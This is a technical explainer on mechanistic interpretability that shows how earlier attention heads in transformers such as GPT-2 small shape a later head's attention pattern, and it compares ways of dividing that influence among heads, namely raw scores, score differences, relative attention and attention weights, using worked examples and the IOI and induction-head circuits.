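# How Earlier Attention Heads Shape a Later Head's Attention Pattern, and How to Divide the Credit

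## Background: how one attention head influences where another looks

An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the ones before it, then copies a mixture of information from them, weighted by the attention each received. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Heads in later layers work on token representations that heads in earlier layers have already altered, so an earlier head can change which tokens a later head attends to.

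Measuring that influence is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow. Researchers in the field use "look", "read" and "write" as shorthand for matrix arithmetic. A head has access to the text only through the vectors it multiplies.

### The residual stream is a sum

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. It starts as the embedding, a vector that encodes the token and (in GPT-2) its position. Each layer computes an output from the running vector and adds that output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

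Just before a given later head, the residual stream at token $t$ is therefore

$$x_t = \sum_i o_t^{(i)},$$

where $o_t^{(i)}$ is whatever component $i$ wrote at that token. The components are the embedding, the attention heads, and the MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, which transform each position separately and move nothing between positions). Software usually stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which hides the individual heads, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. The sum is exact. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting layers from 0, it has 118 terms at every token if one leaves constant bias terms aside: the embedding, 9 MLP outputs and the outputs of 108 earlier heads. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot influence one another.

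### From two vectors to an attention weight

Take one later head and two tokens: a destination token $d$, which does the attending, and a source token $s$, which it may attend to. The head multiplies the destination's residual vector by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the source's residual vector by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key. In GPT-2 small each of these has 64 numbers, the head dimension $d_{\text{head}}$. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, scaled down:

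$$z_{ds} = \frac{x_d^{\top}\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the head's QK matrix. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the destination vector when the source vector is fixed, and vice versa. If part of the destination vector comes from an earlier head, we can therefore compute the score that part would produce on its own.

Dot products are divided by the square root of the head dimension to help training. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, suggests that large dot products push the next step, the softmax, into regions where its gradients are extremely small. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), when query and key entries have roughly unit variance, the variance of their dot product is on the order of the head dimension. With 64 dimensions, the standard deviation is about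 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ brings it back to about 1.

Two operations turn scores into attention weights. First, a causal mask sets the score of every token after $d$ to minus infinity, because a model that predicts the next token must not see it. Then the softmax exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their total:

$$A_{ds} = \frac{e^{z_{ds}}}{\sum_{j \le d} e^{z_{dj}}}.$$

The weights for one destination token are positive and sum to 1, so a source token can gain weight only if others lose some. A head's weights for all destination tokens in a prompt make up its attention pattern on that prompt.

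The information the head copies depends on a third matrix, $W_V$, which turns each source vector into a value. The head averages these values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $d$.

Real models complicate the formula for the score. Some add bias terms to queries and keys, and many use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, prove that under mild conditions one can fold both into the token vectors and keep a single QK matrix per head. Normalization is harder to handle, because most transformers rescale the residual vector before passing it to a head, and the scale depends on the whole vector. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing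 Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace this step with a linear approximation at the actual input. The approximation works for splitting up a score that the model has already computed, but removing a component also changes the true scale.

### Three ways for an earlier head to feed a later one

A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, so an earlier head's output can reach it by three routes. Elhage and colleagues name them after the matrix involved:

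- **Query composition:** the earlier head wrote something at the destination token, and it enters the later head's query.
- **Key composition:** the earlier head wrote something at a source token, and it enters the key there.
- **Value composition:** the earlier head wrote something at a source token, and it enters the value there.

Only query and key composition change where the later head attends, so an account of its attention needs only those two routes. Value composition changes the information the head moves but not its attention pattern. Two heads linked by value composition act much like a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the matrix product of their two patterns. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes the same distinction by using separate graph edges for the query, key and value vectors.

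These two sides differ in reach. Anything written at the destination token changes the query, and with it the scores of all the source tokens at once. Anything written at one source token changes one key, and so one score for this destination. (A token can also attend to itself, in which case the same piece of writing enters on both sides.)

Neither the query nor the key can do much alone, because the attention score is their product. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example. It splits a language model's weight matrices into small subcomponents. One of these, on the query side of an early attention layer, responds strongly to copula verbs such as "is" and "are", but in some sentences this strong response has no causal importance. The query subcomponent affects attention only if an earlier token strongly activates a key subcomponent that it interacts with. A large write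 into a later head's query is therefore weak evidence of influence until we know what the keys contain.

### Key composition at work: the induction head

The best-known example of one head steering another is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Kamath and colleagues use the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In its simplest form the mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

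1. At the first "Sally", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "Aunt", and writes a mark into the residual stream at "Sally" that amounts to "the token before me was Aunt".
2. At the final "Aunt", the later head forms a query from the current token. The key at "Sally" now contains the mark, the two match, and "Sally" gets a high score.
3. The later head copies "Sally" to the final position, where it raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token.

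Without the mark, the later head would have nothing at "Sally" to match on, because the embedding of "Sally" holds no information about what came before it in this text.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLP layers. They tested the heads on random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics couldn't help, and the heads still attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. A software error introduced mistakes into the original diagram of which heads compose with which. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so their attention patterns can't be credited to one earlier head alone.

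The mechanism is even messier in larger models. Kamath and colleagues broke the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are learned directions that often have a readable meaning. The heads that attend from the final "Aunt" to "Sally" appeared to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", in those heads only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. So information stored at the source token does guide the later heads, but it includes more than "preceded by Aunt".

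### Query composition at work: the IOI task

The other standard example comes from indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time across 100,000 such prompts. They traced the behavior to 26 attention heads, mostly by swapping in head outputs from other prompts and watching what changed. The main roles, on the example sentence, are these:

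| Role | Active at | Attends mainly to | Its output feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name-mover heads |
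| Name-mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | the prediction |

The name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9) copy whichever name they attend to. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Their attention stays off "John" largely because of four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), named for the subject S. At the final "to", these heads write information about which name is repeated and where it first occurred into the residual stream, and so into the name movers' queries. Both kinds of information affect where the name movers attend, but the position has the larger effect.

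All three kinds of composition occur in this one circuit. The duplicate-token heads influence the S-inhibition heads mainly through values. This route changes what the S-inhibition heads carry to the final "to" without changing where they look, and what they carry then changes where the name movers look. An attribution that credits each head only for what it wrote directly will assign this influence to the S-inhibition heads. Tracing it to the duplicate-token heads takes one more step back.

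Wang and colleagues did not trace the name movers' keys. They reasoned that because the indirect object comes early in the prompt, its key probably holds little that is specific to the task. Later work suggests that this reasoning fails for at least some prompts. Franco and colleagues traced the inputs of head 9.9 on prompts with the names in the other order, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads write a feature on "Kelly" that a language model automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first, as "Mary" does, the match depends on more generic cues of sentence structure. Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive. Still, head 9.9 seems to rely on different signals to do the same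 job on different prompts, which is a reason to trace the causes of its attention one prompt at a time.

### The question

On a given prompt, a later head attends from one destination token to one source token with some weight. How much of that weight does each earlier head account for, through what it wrote at the destination token and through what it wrote at the source tokens?

People usually present a head's behavior by displaying its attention pattern, which shows where the head attends but doesn't explain why. Kamath and colleagues give the example of "Aunt Sally", where knowing that the model attended to "Sally" is of little use without knowing why it attended to that token rather than the others. Looking at the earlier heads' patterns as well doesn't settle the question. A previous-token head's pattern shows that it attends one token back, but not that another head will use its output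 to determine where to attend. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", yet they steer the name movers away from the first. A large weight may even mean that no source token matched, because many heads attend to the first token of the text in that case.

Franco and Crovella (2024) found in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that the great majority of earlier heads in GPT-2 small write at least something into a later head's query or key subspace, where the later head can read it. A list of every earlier head with some influence would include nearly all of them, so we need to measure how much influence each one has.

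An earlier head's share of the credit depends on which quantity is divided. The score of a single token pair is the easiest to divide, but a high score produces little attention if the other source tokens score just as high. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, instead divide relative attention, which is the score of one source token minus the mean score of the others. The attention weight itself can also be divided, though the softmax makes this harder. An earlier head that raises every source token's score by the same amount gets a large share of the score but no share of the relative attention or the attention weight.

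## Choosing the quantity to explain: score, relative attention or attention weight

The quantity to explain could be the attention score, the difference between two scores, relative attention or the attention weight. Whether an earlier head appears to matter at all can depend on which one is chosen. A small made-up example shows how.

### A constructed example

A later head attends from one destination token to three source tokens: a target, a rival and one other. We want to explain its attention to the target. Three earlier heads are the only contributors to the scores.

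| | Target | Rival | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A adds | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B adds | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Head C adds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total score | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.947 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

These scores are already divided by the square root of the head dimension, so they go straight into the softmax. Without the three heads, every score would be zero and the target's weight would be 1/3. Together the heads raise it to 0.947, and we want to know how much of that rise each head accounts for.

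### The raw score

The target's score of 4 is exactly the sum of 3 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C. This split shows only how strongly this query matches this key and which heads produced the match. It is wrong about how two of the three heads affect attention. Removing C, which supplies a quarter of the target's score, changes the scores to (3, −2, 0) but leaves the target's weight at exactly 0.947. Removing B, which supplies none of the target's score, changes the scores to (4, 1, 1) and lowers the weight to 0.909.

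C drops out because the softmax ignores any amount $c$ that all the scores share:

$$\frac{e^{z_{ds}+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_{dj}+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_{ds}}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_{dj}}} = A_{ds}.$$

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states this as a theorem, which implies that attention depends only on differences between scores.

Real models contain contributions like head C's. Every head in GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector $b_K$ to all of its keys. The query's product with this bias adds the same amount to every source token's score, so it can't affect the attention pattern, however much of the raw score it makes up. (In models with rotary position embeddings, the amount varies with the source token's position, so it can affect the pattern.) *Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a similar case in an image model. The paper splits each key into a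 part common to all patches of the image, a part that depends on the patch's position, and a remainder. The query's product with the common part cancels in the softmax. An earlier head in a language model would be like C if what it wrote into the query matched only something that all the keys share.

The attention weight also depends on the competing scores. In one case that Franco and Crovella (2024) plotted, head 8.6 of GPT-2 small produced a score of 28.1, or about 3.5 after scaling, and a weight of about 0.83. If fifteen other source tokens had scored as high, the weight could not have exceeded 1/16.

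They also tried crediting earlier heads with their full contributions to the scores of two name-mover heads, 9.9 and 10.0. Many heads had high contributions, and the S-inhibition heads, which are known to matter, didn't stand out. The results became much clearer when they kept only a few directions of each QK matrix and left the target quantity unchanged. Shared shifts are therefore probably not the only source of noise in raw scores, and a better target will not remove all of it.

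### The difference between two scores

The simplest repair is to name a rival source token $r$ and explain the gap between the two scores. The two attention weights have the same denominator, so the gap has an exact meaning:

$$z_{ds} - z_{dr} = \ln\frac{A_{ds}}{A_{dr}}.$$

Relative attention, the difference between two tokens' scores, is the quantity to use when explaining why a head attends to one token more than another. It is linear in the scores, so contributions still add up, and a shift shared by both scores cancels. In the constructed example, the gap between the target and the rival is 5, which makes the target's weight about 148 times the rival's. Head A contributes 3 of the 5, B contributes 2 and C contributes nothing. The gap between the target and the third token is 3, all of it from A. B's credit is 2 in the first comparison and 0 in the second, and both figures are correct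 because B only lowers the rival's score.

In the IOI task, the two names are the obvious pair of tokens to compare. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares the attention they receive from heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small, which lower the model's confidence in particular words. The experiment replaced the name movers' input to these heads with activations from prompts containing unrelated names. Afterwards, the average attention weight on the indirect object exceeded the weight on the subject's first mention by only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. This suggests that the name movers' output had been steering both heads toward the indirect object.

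That comparison subtracts attention weights, though, and a difference in weights is harder to interpret than a difference in scores. It is near zero when the two tokens have similar scores, but also when neither gets much attention. For example, weights of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01, even though the first is double the second, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.69.

Neither version accounts for a third token. The target can receive 148 times as much attention as its rival and still receive almost none of the total, if another token in the text scores much higher than both.

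### Relative attention

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, wanted a linear stand-in for the softmax that requires no named rival. Relative attention, a token's margin over the mean of the others, is

$$r_{ds} = z_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{\substack{j \le d \\ j \ne s}} z_{dj}.$$

Here $d$ is both the destination token's position, counting from 1, and the number of source tokens it can attend to, including itself. At the first position there is no other source token to compare with, so the weight is always 1. Franco and Crovella use scores before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The division scales all contributions by the same factor, so it doesn't change their shares.

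Relative attention is the average of the $d-1$ score differences between the chosen token and each of the others. Each difference is linear in the scores and does not change when the same amount is added to every score, so the same is true of their average. Explaining relative attention means explaining why the chosen token scores above the average of the other tokens.

In the constructed example, the target's relative attention is $4 - \frac{-1+1}{2} = 4$. Head A contributes $3 - 0 = 3$. Head B contributes $0 - \frac{-2+0}{2} = 1$, because it lowers the rival's score by 2, which lowers the mean of the two alternatives by 1. Head C contributes $1 - 1 = 0$.

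| Quantity explained | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of target | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Target minus rival | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Target minus other | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Relative attention | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Both the raw score and relative attention happen to total 4, but relative attention gives the better account because it assigns nothing to C, whose removal changes nothing, and something to B, whose removal reduces attention to the target. However, the credits are not proportional to the drops in attention weight. B's credit is a third of A's, but removing A lowers the weight to 0.468, a drop about thirteen times as large as the drop from removing B. Relative attention divides a margin between scores, and equal parts of that margin can correspond to different amounts of attention.

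#### When a high weight guarantees positive relative attention

If a head spread its attention evenly, each source token would get a weight of $1/d$. Franco and Crovella state that whenever a weight exceeds this value, relative attention is positive. The proof is short. Suppose $A_{ds} > 1/d$. Writing out the softmax and clearing the fractions gives

$$d\,e^{z_{ds}} > e^{z_{ds}} + \sum_{j \ne s} e^{z_{dj}}.$$

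Subtract $e^{z_{ds}}$ from both sides and divide by $d-1$:

$$e^{z_{ds}} > \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \ne s} e^{z_{dj}} \;\ge\; \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \ne s} z_{dj}\right).$$

The second step follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values, such as those of the exponential, is at least the function's value at the average. Taking logarithms of the first and last expressions shows that $z_{ds}$ is greater than the mean of the other scores, so $r_{ds} > 0$.

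So if a head gives a token more than an even share of its attention, $1/d$, there is always a positive quantity to divide among the earlier heads. This covers many ordinary cases because $1/d$ is a low threshold. Franco and colleagues examined the weights of three language models and found that unusually concentrated attention begins between 1.5 and 2.5 times that value.

The converse fails, because a token with positive relative attention can still receive less than the uniform weight. Take four source tokens with scores (1, 4, −4, −4). The mean of the last three is −1.33, so the first token has a relative attention of 2.33. Its weight is only 0.047, well below 1/4, because the second token takes 0.952. The two tokens at −4 greatly lower the mean although they receive almost no attention. Positive relative attention shows that a token's score is above the average of the others, but one of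 them may still have a much higher score. This problem doesn't arise with two source tokens, because relative attention is then the difference between their scores.

### The attention weight

The weight is the quantity in the question we started with. It ignores shared shifts, as it must, and no average stands between it and the model's behavior. It is not linear in the scores. The effect of one head's contribution depends on what the other heads have added, and there is no automatic way to cut the weight into pieces that sum to the whole. (Its log-odds are more tractable, but with three or more source tokens they are not linear in all the scores either.)

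| Quantity | Linear in the scores? | Ignores a shared shift? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Yes | No | How strongly do this query and key match? |
| Score difference | Yes | Yes | Why this token and not that one? |
| Relative attention | Yes | Yes | Why does this token score above the average of the others? |
| Attention weight | No | Yes | Why does this token get this share of attention? |

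Franco and Crovella's group has since moved from relative attention to the attention weight. Franco and colleagues report that using relative attention as a linear stand-in for the weight had added spurious components to their circuit traces. Their new circuits are smaller, but they also changed how they define candidate signals, so the reduction can't be attributed to the new target alone.

We can also measure how much a head's whole row of weights changes, without singling out a source token. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this after inserting a concept into a model's activations. It splits the resulting change in scores into a part that came through the query and a part that came through the keys, subtracts one part at a time, and uses KL divergence to measure how far the attention distribution shifts. Over the full context, the two parts had effects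 of similar size on attention, with ratios between 0.63 and 1.63, but the key part had the larger effect on the model's output in every comparison. A large change in an attention pattern can evidently involve tokens that make little difference to the answer, which is a reason to explain the attention to a particular token when we know which one matters.

### What to compare the target with

When the text contains a natural alternative, such as the second name in IOI, the score difference between the two tokens is usually the better linear target. Comparing with the mean score of all other tokens is useful when there is no such alternative, or when someone wants to apply one rule to thousands of attention weights without choosing alternatives by hand. However, the mean counts every source token equally, while the softmax gives more weight to tokens with higher scores.

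Long prompts make this serious. Suppose there are 100 source tokens: a target and a rival that both score 4, and 98 irrelevant tokens that score −6. The target's weight is 0.499. Now compare two possible contributions from an earlier head:

| Contribution | Added to relative attention | Target's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the rival by 2 | 0.02 | 0.877 |
| Lowers all 98 irrelevant tokens by 2 | 1.98 | 0.500 |

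The second contribution gets 98 times as much credit as the first but has almost no effect. Relative attention is safest when there are few source tokens or when the alternatives have roughly similar scores.

The first token of the text causes a different problem because many heads put unused attention there, making it an "attention sink". If we add a first token with a score of 7 to the constructed example, the target's weight falls from 0.947 to 0.047, but its relative attention is still well above zero, at 1.67. The sink has by far the highest score of the tokens competing with the target, but it counts as only one of the three tokens in the mean.

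We can leave out the first token if we say so. The softmax over the remaining tokens gives exactly the old weights rescaled to sum to 1, so the target's weight is again 0.947, now as a share of the attention that did not go to the first token. This changes the question to why the head attends more to the target than to the other words. To learn why the head attended to any of those words at all, we should compare the target with the first token.

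Part of the answer to that second question may involve components other than the earlier heads. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace the sink in GPT-2-style models to an interaction among a learned query bias, the first MLP layer's transformation of the position encoding, and structure in the key weights. But Franco and Crovella also found signals in both source and destination tokens that control attention to the sink. A rule that always drops the first token will therefore miss any earlier head that helps switch a later head on or off.

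We should choose the comparison tokens from the text and the task before looking at the weights, and not drop a token just because its weight is negligible. In the constructed example, dropping such tokens would remove the rival, whose weight is 0.006, and with it all of B's credit. The rival's weight is that low because of B. Without B, it would be 0.045, about seven times as high.

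## Splitting the scores among earlier heads on the query and key sides

Score differences and relative attention are sums and differences of scores, so a method that splits one score among the earlier components can also split both of these quantities. The method adapts a technique that researchers had already used on a model's output.

### From output logits to attention scores

A language model ends by multiplying the residual stream at the last token by an unembedding matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The stream is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. Researchers call this split direct logit attribution. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes it in one line for a head with output $a$:

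$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(a)$ stands for whatever the later layers compute. The term $W_U\,a$ is the head's direct effect, and the rest is its effect through later layers. (Wendler leaves out the final layer normalization for simplicity.)

Logits come from multiplying the residual stream by an unembedding matrix that is the same for every prompt, but an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which are both sums of contributions from earlier components. We can therefore split a score by what those components wrote at the destination token (the query side), at the source token (the key side), or at both.

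For one later head, one destination token $d$ and one source token $s$, the procedure is:

1. Run the model once on the prompt. Save what every component wrote at $d$ and at $s$, and the scale by which the layer normalization before the later head divided each residual vector.
2. Normalize each saved output separately, but divide it by the saved scale, not by a new one computed from that output alone. This is what people mean by freezing the scale.
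3. Multiply the outputs from $d$ by $W_Q$ and the outputs from $s$ by $W_K$. Each component now has its own piece of the query or the key.
4. Take the dot products of the pieces and divide by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.
5. Add everything up and compare the total with the score the model computed. The two should agree to within rounding error. If they don't, something is missing, and the biases are a good place to look.

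In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\tilde o_t^{(i)} = \frac{\gamma \odot \left(o_t^{(i)} - \bar o_t^{(i)}\right)}{\sigma_t}, \qquad q^{(i)} = W_Q^{\top}\,\tilde o_d^{(i)}, \qquad k^{(j)} = W_K^{\top}\,\tilde o_s^{(j)},$$

where $\bar o_t^{(i)}$ is the mean of the output's entries, $\gamma$ is a set of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma_t$ is the frozen scale at token $t$. The biases make up one more piece on each side.

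Step 3 discards most of what a component wrote. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that the rank of a QK matrix is at most the head dimension. A query in GPT-2 small therefore depends on at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and a component can write a vector with a very large norm at the destination token and still contribute nothing to the score.

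This split depends on the prompt. Elhage and colleagues also measure composition from the weights alone. For query composition between an earlier head and a later one, they compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\top} W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F},$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the later head's QK matrix, $W_{OV}$ is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. For key composition they drop the transpose. They then subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. The result shows how well the two heads' weights line up in general. It can't show whether the later head used the earlier one's output on a given prompt, because that depends on what the earlier head wrote and what the other side of the dot product contained.

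### Query side, key side and pairs

The same score has three exact splits:

$$z_{ds} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{q^{(i)} \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \;=\; \sum_j \frac{q_d \cdot k^{(j)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \;=\; \sum_i \sum_j \frac{q^{(i)} \cdot k^{(j)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The sum over $i$ alone is the query-side split, which keeps the whole key fixed, so the key has the same role as a word's unembedding vector in logit attribution. The sum over $j$ alone is the key-side split, which keeps the whole query fixed. The double sum is a table of component pairs, in which each row sum is a component's query-side contribution and each column sum is a component's key-side contribution.

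On the query side, an earlier head gets one number for every source token, as in the previous section's table of heads A, B and C. Franco and colleagues collect such numbers into vectors with one entry per source position, and the vectors sum exactly to the later head's row of scores. On the key side, an earlier head has a separate entry for each source token where it wrote.

For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each side has 118 earlier components and one bias piece, so the full table has 119 × 119 = 14,161 entries for a single pair of tokens. It therefore makes sense to start with the row and column totals and break down only the large ones.

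A single entry in the table can account for a mechanism. When Elhage and colleagues expand the scores of a two-layer model in this way, the term that makes an induction head pairs the current token's embedding, in the query, with the output of a previous-token head, in the key. The table shows that the two matter because they match each other, whereas row totals would show only that the embedding matters to the query, and column totals only that the previous-token head matters to the key.

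### Why query-side and key-side shares don't add up

In a new constructed example, the total score is 4. The query consists of E, from the destination token's embedding, and H, from an earlier head. The key consists of F, from the source token's embedding, and K, from another earlier head that wrote at the source token.

| | F | K | Query-side total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
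| Key-side total | 1 | 3 | 4 |

H's query-side contribution is 3.5 and K's key-side contribution is 3. They add up to 6.5, more than the whole score, because both include the 3 from the pair HK.

Both figures are correct. With the scales frozen, removing H lowers the score from 4 to 0.5, and removing K lowers it from 4 to 1. Removing both also leaves 0.5, so the joint effect is 3.5. The 3 in the HK cell exists only because H and K match, and the score doesn't determine how much of it belongs to each head. Giving each head half, as a Shapley division would, is a convention we have to add.

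Row totals can be added to each other, and so can column totals. The query-side totals sum to the score, as do the key-side totals. The joint effect of a row and a column is the sum of their totals minus the cell they share, here 3.5 + 3 − 3 = 3.5. Likewise, if an earlier head wrote at both tokens, its full direct effect is its row total plus its column total, minus the cell that pairs its own query piece with its own key piece.

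Entries can be negative, so one component's share of a score can exceed 100%, even on one side, while the other components' shares add up to a negative percentage.

#### Splitting a score difference

Subtracting one source token's table from another's, cell by cell, explains the difference in their scores. Suppose a rival token has the same F in its key but no K. Its score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is 3 less than the target's. The other entries cancel, so the whole difference is in the HK cell. H's query-side contribution to the difference and K's key-side contribution are therefore both 3.

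If these are the only two source tokens, the target's attention weight is 0.953. Removing either H or K lowers it to 0.5, which eliminates the preference. In that sense, H and K each account for 100% of the preference, and saying so is accurate as long as the side (query or key) is given for each.

In a real prompt, K will usually have written something at the rival token as well. A previous-token head, for example, writes at nearly every token. K's key-side contribution to the score difference is then the amount it added to one score minus the amount it added to the other. A head that writes the same vector at both tokens contributes nothing to the difference, even if that vector raises both scores.

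### Two early uses on GPT-2 small

Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, apply the pairwise split to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. These are therefore early demonstrations and offer little evidence of how well the split works in large current models.

#### Why head 10.7 prefers the indirect object

The words that head 10.7 suppresses are ones that other components have already predicted. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues asked which parts of the query and the keys make it prefer "Mary", the indirect object, to the first "John" when it attends from the final "to". They explained the difference between the two scores, which has the same form as a single score because one query multiplies both keys:

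$$\Delta s = x_{\text{to}}^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \left(x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}}\right).$$

They then split $x_{\text{to}}$ and the difference in brackets by component. The largest contributions came from heads 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and the first MLP layer, MLP 0, on the key side. The biases had little effect.

These entries fit what the components do. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers, which have already copied "Mary" to the final token. MLP 0 carries much of the information about which word a token is. When the researchers subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after MLP 0 added its output, GPT-2's average loss on ordinary text fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. So head 10.7 appears to match a predicted word at the destination with the same word in the text. This agrees with the earlier experiment that replaced the name movers' input.

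McDougall, Conmy and colleagues then split each component's contribution further to test whether head 10.7 responds to the predicted word itself. If it does, the part of the name movers' output that matters should lie along the unembedding vector of "Mary", the direction that raises that name's logit. They divided each query piece into a part along this vector and a part perpendicular to it, and divided each key piece in the same way with respect to MLP 0's output. The perpendicular part of the query was slightly more important for both name movers. The component split had found the right heads, but the unembedding direction explained less than half of their effect. The researchers don't know what the perpendicular part represents.

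MLP 0 has a large share on the key side, but the rest of the key also matters. In a separate test on ordinary text, the researchers took cases where head 10.7 was especially useful and kept only the part of the key input along the word's MLP 0 vector. Attention to the tokens the head had attended to most, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09.

#### What head 10.0 responds to, and who supplied it

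Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, split scores among labeled features instead of whole component outputs. They described each IOI prompt by three features: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. To get a vector for each value of each feature, they averaged a head's queries over the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. They did the same for keys and outputs, using 20,000 prompts. A query is then approximately the overall average plus three feature vectors, and a score is approximately the sum of the dot products between each term in the query and each term in the key.

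For head 10.0, another name mover, most of these dot products were close to zero. The exceptions were:

- the subject's name in the query with the subject's name in the key, at its first mention;
- name order in the query with name order in the key, at both names;
- the indirect object's name in the query with the same name in the key, at the indirect object.

The last of these was negative, which is odd for a head that copies that name. Head 10.0's query lowers its attention to both names, so the head depends on their order to tell them apart. The researchers did not find this effect in heads 9.6 and 9.9.

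They then split head 10.0's query by earlier head and by feature at the same time, to find which heads had put the indirect object's name into it. The S-inhibition heads supplied the subject's name and the order, as expected from the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but no significant amount of the indirect object's name, which came from heads 9.6 and 9.9. So these two name movers in layer 9 also influence a name mover in layer 10, turning its attention away from the right answer.

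This last step depends on the first because Makelov and colleagues measured each head's contribution by projecting it onto the query, not onto a key. The projection shows what the query is made of, but a part of the query can be large without affecting a particular score. Here, the negative dot product at the indirect object shows that this part does affect the score. The analysis also depends on choosing the right three attributes, and the patterns were less clear when the researchers computed the feature vectors in other ways.

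Makelov and colleagues gave the average query and the average key their own entries in the table, which is worth doing in any split. A plain component split measures each contribution against an output of zero, so a head that writes the same vector on every prompt gets credit for it. The separate entries distinguish what a head always does from what it did because of this prompt.

### What breaks the exact sum, and how to repair it

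#### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a residual vector's entries, divides the vector by their standard deviation, multiplies it by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues show that one can fold everything except the division into the neighboring weight matrices. The software that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues used does this automatically without changing the model's output probabilities.

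Freezing the scale deals with the division. The split is exact when the frozen scale is the one the model used on the prompt. Makelov and colleagues also describe an approximate version that uses the average scale over many prompts. They justify this by observing that the scales on their prompts stay close to the average.

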